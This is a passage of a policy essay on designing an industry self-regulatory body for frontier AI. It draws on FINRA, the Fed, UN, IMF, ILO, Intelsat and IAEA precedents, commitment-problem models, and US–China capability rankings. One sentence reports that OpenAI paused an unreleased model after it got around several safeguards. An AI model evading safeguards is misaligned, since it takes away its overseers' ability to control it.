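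Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised a similar concern about Hassabis's plan, which would start with voluntary testing. Kahn reports that Bengio saw the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to compulsory rules and independent audits of compliance. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who defends the FINRA model, is more comfortable with starting voluntarily. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), he notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. By then, stockbrokers had been regulating themselves for more than 40 years, and few people who worry about frontier AI would accept a voluntary period that long.

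### Who draws the line around "frontier"?

Several of the model's defenders agree that existing members should not decide who has to join. Thomas would leave that decision to the government supervisor, and Hoefer also opposes giving it to members. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) would have the thresholds set by CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Taking the decision away from members would remove their most direct means of entrenching themselves, though companies would still lobby the government and supply much of its information.

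They disagree more about how new companies should fit in. The Washington Examiner article would exempt startups that use someone else's model and researchers who experiment with open ones. Thomas wants the threshold low enough to include startups that train new models of their own, so that they can vote, and argues that taking part costs very little compared with the computing power. That is probably true for a startup with billions of dollars. It is less clear for one that has just crossed the threshold, particularly if the real burden is a month's delay rather than a fee, because that delay may badly hurt a company with one model and little cash.

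A rule that looks neutral could be impossible for open-weight developers to follow. A closed developer can watch for misuse and withdraw a model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded it. A rule that required both would in effect ban open weights. There could be a good safety reason for such a ban, but it would also remove some of the closed developers' cheapest competitors. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Closed developers have a strong commercial interest in how regulators treat models like that.

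Thomas's plan protects open-weight developers to some extent. The supervisor, rather than their competitors, would write the rules for open models. It would also keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. A developer would pay only if a model failed and a modified version had to be retested. Companies that deployed a registered model would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards.

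But a model could not be used in the United States until it was registered, so a slow or underfunded supervisor would delay open models while closed ones moved through a well-funded private body. Open-weight developers would also have no vote in that body, whose tests the supervisor would probably copy. A deadline for testing open models, with enough money for the supervisor to meet it, would matter more to these developers than a single seat.

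The definition of harm can also favor some companies. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Tech Policy Press), objects that Google's proposal creates a special regulator for cyberattacks and biological threats but leaves harms to workers, news publishers and artists mostly to existing law. Gondwe also objects to telling the regulator to consider "speed to market in a global race", because this could make caution look unpatriotic. These criticisms are fair. Google put its definition forward without a seat, but a seat would let it defend that definition each time the regulator considered expanding its work. There is still a reasonable case for a narrow regulator, because one that covered every harm from AI would give its members far more power to misuse.

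### Would a public majority be enough?

A public majority works only if the public governors attend. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public and 10 industry governors, the industry governors would outvote the public ones if three public governors were absent. Allensworth's findings suggest that this is a real danger on obscure boards. It is not inevitable, since at the New York Fed the government-appointed Class C directors attended 85% of full board meetings, compared with 70% for the bankers. An AI body could pay its public governors properly and require a public majority among those present for any vote.

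Ensuring that the public governors are independent is harder. A congressional study found that 48% of the Fed's Class B directors in 1990 were former bank officers, directors or employees, although these directors are supposed to represent the public. In September 2026, the Fed's inspector general reported in *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes* that the Board of Governors does not screen candidates for Class C seats for possible conflicts of interest before appointing them.

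The problem would be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. FINRA's ban on material business ties would not cover a professor who expects a job offer next year. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn of "composition drift", in which a board gradually moves away from the public's priorities as its public members' conflicts of interest change. Gondwe would restrict moves between the regulator and the companies. A waiting period of a year or two after leaving the board seems sensible, but a very strict rule could exclude most experts.

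According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because that person had worked for Anthropic. A past job can be a real conflict of interest, but officials who object to a candidate for political reasons can also use it as an excuse to reject them.

### Do elected seats help?

Thomas would have developers elect the industry governors, but the Fed's experience suggests that such elections may not be very competitive. Of 299 elections that Adams examined, 240 had only one candidate. Bankers' seats were contested more often than the others, but only 47 times out of 149. Bankers with a leadership post in the industry's main lobbying group never faced an opponent, though they made up only about 3% of the bankers elected.

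Large banks were also more likely to win seats. The Fed limits this by dividing banks into three groups by size, which take turns electing directors, and by giving each bank one vote within its group. An AI body could similarly let smaller developers elect one of the industry governors. But with perhaps a dozen members, the groups would be so small that their members could privately agree on the winner before each vote.

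Elected governors would still share their industry's interests. Elections may prevent Google from writing a rule against Anthropic, but they don't stop the two companies from writing one against a startup that isn't a member yet.

### Can a supervisor correct the rules?

A supervisor that can rewrite rules is a stronger safeguard, because it can act even if the whole board favors the industry. FERC lacks this power. It can order NERC to write a standard but, as Thomas notes, cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does. The threat may be enough to keep FINRA's drafts acceptable, or the SEC may defer to FINRA, and counting the rewritten rules can't show which.

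In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the stock exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left too many gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Frazier accepts that some of this added control was justified but warns that it makes self-regulation slower and more like ordinary government. To limit the delay, an AI body could reserve slow reviews for decisions that exclude a company or set the terms of entry, and let technical updates to tests take effect quickly.

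A supervisor's power over rules does little to fix weak enforcement. The SEC approved FINRA's "restricted" label, and the dispute is about whether FINRA has used it. To catch weak enforcement in AI, the supervisor would need to repeat some of the private body's tests and publish how often the results differed. It would also need stable leadership and good technical staff. CAISI, the most likely supervisor in Thomas's plan, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months, Kahn reports. A supervisor in that condition would probably rely on the companies it was supposed to check.

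### Keeping the money away from the standards

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the composition of a board can guarantee independence and would split up the work instead. One organization would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Other institutions would then evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a research organization that can handle classified work, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

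Industry-funded evaluation has been compared to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. The agencies had an incentive to give good ratings because a disappointed bank could go to another agency. Separate funding would remove that incentive from the people who write AI standards. AI companies would also have to commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

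The design would also limit what rivals learn. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go only to the developer concerned, and dangerous technical details would be classified. That would be much safer than letting a board with industry governors hear disputes about unreleased models.

Its main weakness is that Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a source of funding for the standards themselves. Congress could fund them, but Thomas prefers industry funding because congressional budgets are unreliable. Gondwe's proposal to require industry funding by law and have someone independent administer it may be a better compromise. It would break the rule against industry money, but a company that can't withhold its payment has little leverage over a regulator, and that probably matters more than where the money comes from.

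Frazier would divide the work by subject instead. Separate private bodies would test for cyber and biological risks, each overseen by a government agency with existing expertise in the field. No single board could control the whole market, and agencies could compare evaluators to find the lenient ones. But developers might try to get a model classified under the body that was easiest to satisfy, so Frazier would have CAISI set minimum standards for all of them.

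Under either division, regulators would still depend on companies for knowledge. In the Council on Foreign Relations design, engineers paid by the developers would build the testing tools. If those tools measured a danger badly, it might get little attention no matter how independent the standards were. Evaluators should therefore have some money to build their own tests.

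## What happens to the bargain when capability shifts?

A guaranteed role usually reflects who was strong when the founders signed. If the balance of power then changes quickly, one side will want a different deal, and both sides can foresee this before they sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from an agreement, but one knows that the other will later have good reason to break it and that nobody could prevent the breach.

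Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain preventive wars. War is wasteful, so there is always some settlement that both states would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep its demands modest later, so its rival may attack while it still can, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even if the rival doesn't expect to be attacked and hasn't misjudged anyone's intentions.

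*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism can operate wherever two sides repeatedly divide something valuable, cannot bind themselves to a future division, and can each use their power now to lock in a share, which wastes part of the total. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the surplus, which is the total minus what each side could secure alone. The shift has to be large. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, patient states fight over an expected shift only if it changes their chances of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

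The problem also arises within states. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell had already found the mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and "policy insulation", in which politicians protect a policy from their opponents even though this makes it work less well. Powell notes that one reason bargainers cannot commit themselves is that one Congress cannot bind another. An American developer with a reserved seat would face the same problem, because a later Congress could abolish the seat.

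### A leader that expects to weaken

Suppose a leading developer and the other members of a proposed AI body will divide 100 units of benefit today and 100 tomorrow. The leader could act alone today, for example by racing ahead and buying up the supply of chips. That would lock in 60 units for it in each period, or 120 in total, and leave the others with a total of 30. The remaining 50 units would be lost, so everyone could do better by agreeing.

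But the leader expects to lose most of its lead by tomorrow, when acting alone would bring it only 10 units. The others can offer it all 100 units today. Tomorrow they will have no reason to give it more than 10, whatever they promise now. The best offer the leader can believe is therefore worth 110 units, 100 today and 10 tomorrow, so it refuses and acts alone.

Powell's condition gives the same answer. The others can be sure of only 30 units in total today, but 90 if the leader waits until tomorrow, so power shifts by 60. The surplus is 200 − (120 + 30) = 50. The shift exceeds the surplus by 10, the same amount by which the offer falls short.

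A guaranteed role worth 20 units tomorrow closes the gap, because the leader gets 120 by agreeing, the same as it would get by acting alone. The others end up with 80 instead of 30, so they should be willing to grant the role. In the single-period case, a role only had to make membership as good as staying out at that moment, but here it also compensates the leader for strength it is about to lose.

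Tomorrow, however, the others can gain 10 by stripping the leader of its role and giving it only the 10 units it could get alone. The role lasts only if they would lose more than 10 by doing so. A veto over amendments may not be enough, because the others could found a new body without the old leader. They would hesitate if this meant losing inspection rights and trained staff, or if it made other members doubt their own guarantees. Technology could also make the leader harder to remove. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, AI chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them, so the others could not drop an approver without replacing or reprogramming the chips.

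Fearon also suggests that the rising side could hand over some of the sources of its new strength. If the others gave the leader enough chips to raise its outside option tomorrow from 10 to 20, the leader would not need a role or have to trust anyone's promise. But the others would be strengthening a developer that the body is supposed to restrain.

The agreement can also cause the shift. A leader that pauses its training gives its rivals time to catch up, and one that shares its models helps them directly. Powell describes a mildly encouraging result of Fearon's, that the two sides can keep striking new bargains without fighting if each concession changes the balance only slightly. A concession that changes it abruptly is more dangerous. This is a reason to share access to a frontier model in stages rather than hand over its weights all at once.

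The example assumes that the leader knows it will weaken, which is doubtful for AI. If the leader thinks its outside option tomorrow is equally likely to be 10 or 60, the average is 35, and an offer of 100 units today is enough for it to sign without any guaranteed role. Uncertainty makes the agreement easier to reach, but its terms will poorly match the leader's actual outside option, whether that turns out to be 10 or 60.

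The other assumption is that acting alone today secures a large share tomorrow. If rivals would catch up, the leader might get 60 today and only 10 tomorrow, and the others could easily match that. So this argument for a guaranteed role applies mainly to leaders that could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, perhaps by controlling the supply of chips or using their best model to build the next. In the extreme case, the first state to build superintelligence might never lose its advantage. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence.

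### A leader that pulls further ahead

Now suppose that acting alone is worth 40 units to the leader, while a seat on the body is worth 50, so it joins. Later it pulls so far ahead that acting alone is worth 80, but the seat is still worth only 50. It can then leave, stay and ignore the decisions it dislikes, or demand another 30 units. If its departure would leave the others with 5, they will probably give in, since meeting the demand would leave them with 20. The body survives, but it restrains the leader much less than its founders intended.

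The others may expect this and act first, as in Fearon's account of preventive war. A state that controls chip exports, for example, could cut off the supply. Most members of an AI body would have no such means, and might accept a seat for the leader because some influence for a few years is better than none.

China has taken a milder version of this course in development finance. It stayed in the World Bank but led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has a blocking minority. Many scholars think its lagging share of World Bank votes was one reason it did so. A leader that outgrows its seat in an AI governance body may likewise keep the seat and do the work it cares about elsewhere.

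### Who would hold seats fixed in 2023?

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Five days later, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum and announced that they would establish its charter, governance and funding. If Congress had created a binding AI body that summer, either group would have been an obvious choice for its reserved seats.

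The table compares both lists with the leaders of 2026. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The last column uses each developer's best model.

| Developer | White House commitments, July 2023 | Founder of the Forum, July 2023 | Score if above 50, July 2026 | Top three, December 2026 |
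|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 60 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 59 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | – | 51 | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Amazon | Yes | – | – | – |
| Inflection | Yes | – | – | – |
| Moonshot | – | – | 57 | – |
| xAI | – | – | 54 | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | 51 | – |

The lists have held up better at the very top than one might expect, since both include all three leaders of December 2026. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives their best models 65, 62 and 62 points and says their models make up almost all of the top ten.

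Four of the seven White House seats would now belong to companies outside the top three, and with one vote each, those four could outvote the three leaders. The Forum's shorter list has only one such company, Microsoft, but the list omits Meta, whose best model was within five points of the leaders in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Neither list includes xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days before the White House event, or Moonshot, a Chinese company that was then a few months old.

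Inflection shows how quickly the holder of a named seat can lose its capability. In March 2024, eight months after the commitments, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. A seat in Inflection's name would have stayed with the company while most of the expertise moved to Microsoft, which would already have had a seat. The other members could have removed Inflection and lost little. But if Inflection had held a veto over amendments, it could have blocked its own removal, and a buyer might have wanted the company mainly for its veto.

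The choice of date also matters. In early June 2026 only two developers had a model above 50. Six weeks later, six did, and Google was not among them. Kahn notes that Google had announced a new flagship model in May but still had not released it in late July, reportedly because it did poorly on some coding tests. Founders who gave seats to the top three developers in mid-July would have chosen Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, leaving out Google, which was back among the leaders by December.

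The three current leaders may already be outgrowing the Forum. They are planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although the Forum includes almost every major American developer. This is consistent with leaders wanting a body of their own, but a simpler explanation is that the Forum was not designed to accredit auditors or set binding standards for companies.

### How far apart are the United States and China?

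Seats for states would have needed less revision than seats for developers. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Founders who reserved seats for the United States and China in 2023 would probably choose the same two countries today.

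The size of the gap is much harder to pin down. In April 2026, Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). In the same month, CAISI, the US government's testing office, found that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). These figures could both be right, because when many models score close to the maximum on a test, a small difference in scores can represent months of progress.

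Moonshot's Kimi K3 then contradicted most estimates of how far China trailed the United States. In mid-June the best open-weight models scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 16 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July with a score of 57, three points behind Fable 5, and Moonshot scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, according to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

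Kimi K3 was part of a broader narrowing of the performance gap between Chinese and US AI. A week after its launch, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's from the spring.

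By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth on the Intelligence Index with 47 points, 18 behind the leader. This was partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Qi notes that the same model had ranked fourth under the old tests. The change in measurement therefore moved its developer down eight places without any change in the model.

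Qi thinks the new tests are better because they measure long, difficult work and reveal weaknesses that older ones missed. That is plausible, since developers can't easily train a model for questions they haven't seen. Earlier evidence also suggested that Kimi K3's strengths were uneven. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws. A safety body would probably care more about that ability than about front-end coding, so a country that looks like an equal on a general index may not be one on the risks the body exists to manage.

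The gap between closed and open-weight models also affects the bargain, because it limits how long a closed developer's lead is valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed frontier between January and May 2026. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If the gap stays about this size, a developer that keeps out of an AI body to protect its lead is protecting an advantage of about half a year.

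Chinese companies may not keep catching up. Qi argues that American restrictions on chips and a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, are closing off the routes that let them do so. In February Anthropic linked about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to teams connected with three Chinese developers, which have not confirmed all the details. A headline in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months.

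Leads may also start to compound. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because the company uses AI in its research. If the best model helps most in building its successor, the leader pulls further ahead with each model. Qi considers this possible but acknowledges there is not yet enough evidence of such a lasting difference between the two countries.

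These swings matter for a treaty because they change which side wants guarantees. In July 2026, American negotiators could have expected their lead to vanish, so they had reason to want a veto that would outlast it. By December they could expect the lead to grow, and might have seen little reason to accept a role equal to China's. China's incentives would have changed in the opposite direction. Terms that both countries found acceptable in July might have looked unfair to one of them by December.

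A reserved seat for a Chinese company would be even harder to assign. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. DeepSeek was the obvious choice in early 2025, Zhipu had a good claim in June 2026, and Moonshot overtook it in July. A seat held by the Chinese state would avoid this problem, although the companies might then have little say.

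### Strength that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that an internal model had solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July the model was still unreleased, and OpenAI had paused its deployment after it got around several safeguards, according to Kahn. The index that month showed OpenAI one point behind Anthropic, but it did not count this model or any that Anthropic might have been testing privately.

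Even a public ranking may not reflect which models people can use. In mid-June, Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index although the American government had forced Anthropic to disable it. A rule that allocated seats to developers by the best model each had in use would have treated Anthropic differently from a rule that counted the best model each had built.

Developers cannot settle the matter just by announcing how strong they are. Fearon points out that states have reason to exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and sometimes to hide it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan could have lost its advantage by explaining how it planned to win. A developer might similarly exaggerate an internal model's abilities to get more votes, or conceal the model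 to avoid oversight and keep rivals from copying its methods.

In the two-period example, suppose the others don't know whether the leader can lock in 60 units per period or only 45. A leader that can lock in 45 would accept 90 in total, which leaves the others with 110. If they offer 90 to a leader that can lock in 60, it acts alone and they get only 30. Offering 120, including the guaranteed role, leaves them with 80 in either case. They should therefore grant the role if they think the chance that the leader can lock in 60 is above 37.5%. A weaker leader gains 30 units by passing for a stronger one, so the others should expect a weaker leader to bluff.

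Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models could reduce the guesswork. But a new body would have no authority to demand that access until its founders had agreed on who gets which seats, so they might have to base the first allocation on little more than public scores and the companies' own claims.

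## Can seats be made to move or expire?

The founders of an AI body will probably misallocate some of its first reserved seats, and even a good allocation may be out of date within a year or two. It therefore matters how easily members can reassign or end a seat. Five older bodies have chosen their privileged members in different ways.

| Body | Who gets the guaranteed role | What a change requires | What has happened |
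|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Five states named in the Charter | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five | The five have kept their seats and vetoes since 1945 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Ten states "of chief industrial importance" | A decision of the governing body to revise the list; five of the ten must agree to abolish it | States have joined and left the list, but it still exists |
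| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Votes follow quotas, guided by a formula | 85% of the votes | A shift agreed in 2010 took effect in 2016 |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Votes followed use of the satellites | Nothing, since recalculation was routine | The American share fell by about half |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States "most advanced" in atomic technology | A yearly decision of the outgoing board | Mostly the same states, with one political replacement |

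### Names in the UN Charter

Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter XVIII*, requires amendments to win a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". The members have enlarged the Council only once. In December 1963 the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to add four elected seats. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favor. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five later ratified the amendment, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

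President Lyndon Johnson gave the American reasons in a message to the Senate, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). The UN had grown from 51 members to 114, and the share of African and Asian states had risen from a quarter to more than half. Johnson also assured senators that the permanent seats and the veto would stay as they were. The amendment reduced the five permanent members' combined share of the voting power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, by less than one percentage point. Blocking it would have offended nearly a hundred states for almost no benefit, so the episode is poor evidence that veto holders would accept a real loss.

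The Chinese and Soviet seats on the UN Security Council passed to new holders without an amendment, because the only question each time was who counted as the existing member. If an AI charter didn't specify who holds a company's seat after a merger, the answer would depend on who had the most influence at the time.

Larger reforms have stalled. The Assembly decided in 2008 to open negotiations on the Council's membership and has extended them at every session since, according to the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council*. On 28 July 2026 it extended them again, into its next session. India's ambassador complained that the talks had been through 17 cycles of death and rebirth with "no liberation in sight", IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) reported. The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the process personally, according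 to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026). However, AlBanai (2026), a co-chair of the talks, wrote in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* that approaches were more structured and concrete than in earlier years.

Disagreement among other states also holds up Security Council reform. In a United Nations transcript from February 2026, the chairs noted that states are divided between two main models, one with new permanent members and one without. India, which wants a permanent seat, argues that adding only elected members would leave the power of the five intact (News On AIR's *India cautions UNSC reforms fail if expansion limited to only non-permanent category* (2026)). The voting-power figures from 1965 support that argument. But 13 countries led by Italy, including India's rival Pakistan, oppose new permanent seats,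 and IANS, an Indian news agency, blames them for the deadlock. China insists on consensus in the talks, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026). That gives every opponent a way to hold up the negotiations, even though the Charter would let two-thirds of the members outvote any opponent outside the permanent five.

An AI body that reserved seats for leading developers by name could face the same difficulty. Companies with seats might oppose adding new ones, and so might the companies just behind them, because each would rather have no new seat than see a close competitor get it.

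### The ILO's industrial states

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its governing body for the members "of chief industrial importance". The organization's constitution has the governing body decide which members qualify "as occasion requires", after an impartial committee has considered the question. A state can appeal to the organization's full conference, but the new list applies in the meantime.

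The ILO chose its first eight industrial states in 1919 using statistics that were supposed to keep politics out of the choice. According to Gidney's *The development dichotomy*, it relied on relative economic indicators, which favored small, industrialized European countries over countries like India, whose economy was large in total but poor for its size. Colonial India immediately contested the method and won a seat in 1922.

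The list has changed since then. Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands were among the eight industrial states in 1944, when the delegates met for the *Renewal of the Composition of the Governing Body*, but none is among today's ten. Still, "as occasion requires" sets no date, and the present ten have held their seats for decades. In spring 2026 the governing body agreed to make a new determination, with a committee of experts and a decision due that November, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026).

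Abolishing the seats has proved harder than revising the list. In 1986 the conference adopted an amendment that would end the guarantee and make all government seats elective. It takes effect only when two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including at least five of the ten industrial states. Well over 100 members have ratified it, so the harder condition is getting five of the industrial states. India and Italy ratified it long ago, but the amendment was still not in force in spring 2026.

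Any six of the industrial states can stop the amendment by doing nothing, without having to vote against equality in public or explain themselves, though no single state has a veto. An AI charter could avoid this by counting seat holders as consenting unless they formally object within a year or two.

### The IMF's formula and the 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund has an advisory formula for how much say each member should have. It weights the size of a country's economy at 50%, its openness to trade and finance at 30%, the variability of its foreign receipts at 15%, and its reserves at 5%. The measure of economic size is a compromise, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% adjusted for local prices, as Forethought notes. The IMF then raises the total to the power of 0.95, which slightly favors small countries. A country that scores ten times as high as another before this step gets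 a result about 8.9 times as high.

Changing IMF members' actual quotas, which determine most of their votes, requires 85% of the total votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block a change alone. A country's quota also cannot change without its consent, so even a small member with more votes than the formula suggests can refuse to give them up.

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and to shift more than six percentage points of quota share toward fast-growing and underrepresented countries, which would move China up to third place. The American government had helped negotiate the deal, which preserved its veto, but the deal included an amendment that needed Congress's approval. Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The new quotas took effect in January 2016, based on economic data that ended in 2008. In 2023 the governors agreed to raise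 all quotas by half without changing anyone's share.

A five-year delay would matter far more in AI, where the leading developers can change within weeks. A formula is of little use to an AI body if the members who stand to lose from a result must approve it each time.

### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

Intelsat came much closer to moving votes automatically. The United States started in 1964 with about 61% of the votes. New members could receive up to 17%, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the starting American share as 60.1%, but that is probably an error. A share of 60.1% could have shrunk to 49.9%, yet the paper also reports that the American share could never fall below 50.5%, which fits a starting share of about 61%.

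These first shares were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers also counted, which helped the United States by including calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and tied each member's share to its actual use of the satellites. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s. With 40%, the United States could still have blocked any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. But the board could also pass a decision, whatever the vote shares, if no more than three governors withheld their support, so the United States needed allies to block anything.

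The United States had accepted in 1964 that it might later lose its majority. American officials wanted a quick victory in the space race, and they feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system serving only rich countries. European governments would sign quickly on terms that favored the United States only if it promised to renegotiate later. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible and used it to settle the decisions they cared about most. The main one was the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and need only simple ground stations, so poorer countries could use them. By 1969 the satellite system covered the world.

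Losing votes was also easier to bear because votes were tied to investment. A member whose share fell had to invest less and got some of its capital back. When the American share fell, for example, other members bought part of the American stake.

Forethought suggests that the United States might make a similar trade over AI, accepting less influence later in return for control over early decisions. It adds that the trade would be less attractive if American dominance were growing. That is a serious limitation, because a lead in AI might compound in a way that a lead in satellites did not.

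### "Most advanced" in atomic energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency fills some of its board seats by judging which members have the most advanced technology. Each year, the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium and similar materials. It then adds the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten, which brings the total to 13. The statute does not define "most advanced", so the board can adapt as the technology changes.

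It can also use that freedom for other purposes. In 1977 the board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced member in Africa. South Africa was clearly ahead, with a uranium enrichment program and a secret plan to build nuclear weapons, but most of the board wanted to isolate its apartheid government. South Africa got the seat back after apartheid ended. The moral case against apartheid was strong, but the replacement had little to do with atomic technology, and it removed from the board a country whose nuclear work most needed watching. An AI body could face the same choice over a Chinese developer if China's government fell out with most members.

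The IAEA's rule has identified the obvious leaders fairly well, and a mistake does little harm because no designated state has a veto. The group of states that build most of the world's reactors also changes slowly. A vague standard would cause more trouble in AI, where several companies can plausibly claim third place in the same month.

### Bodies with competitors adapt faster

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy attributes such differences to whether members have good alternatives to the institution. Members dissatisfied with their share of power can credibly threaten to leave or to do less through the institution if they can do nearly as well elsewhere, and the others then have to accommodate them. Without a good alternative, the threat isn't credible and old privileges last.

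Lipscy's best comparison is between the IMF and the World Bank, which were founded at the same conference and have mostly the same members and much the same voting system. A country that wants to finance development abroad can use regional banks or its own aid agency instead of the World Bank. Emergency lending to countries in a financial crisis is harder to do alone, because it works best with nearly universal membership and a large common pool of money. As the theory predicts, Japan's economic growth led to it gaining the second-largest share in the World Bank in 1984, but it didn't reach joint second place in the IMF until the early 1990s.

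China fits the theory less well. Its World Bank votes have lagged well behind its economy, even though it had enough money to found a bank of its own. Competition seems to make an institution adapt faster, but not fully. Still, the broad pattern extends to the Security Council, which has no competitor that can authorize force or impose sanctions on every state in the world.

The theory suggests that an AI body that only writes testing standards would have to keep its seats fairly up to date with who leads the field, because developers could take their models to a rival organization. A body that controlled chips everywhere would have no rival, so its first seat holders could keep their roles long after losing their lead. Seats would therefore be hardest to change in the body that could do most about AI risk, and its founders have the most reason to include rules for moving or ending seats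 from the start.

### Seats that follow computing power

Computing power is the easiest measure to use, since chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Suppose an AI body gives votes in proportion to installed computing power, and one developer owns 20 of 100 units. If it buys another 10, its share rises to 27.3% (30 of 110). If decisions require three-quarters of the votes, the developer can now block them alone, even if it never uses the new chips.

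Linking votes to payments, as Intelsat did, would discourage this only slightly. If the body had a budget the size of FINRA's, $1.3 billion, another 7.3% of the costs would be about $95 million a year, which is cheap for a company that spends tens of billions on data centers. Counting only chips in use would be better, but a developer could keep its chips busy with pointless work.

Members would also argue over who should get credit for the chips. An American company's data center in Norway could count for the company, for Norway, for the United States, or for the developer that rents it. Each choice would favor someone, as counting long domestic calls favored the United States in Intelsat.

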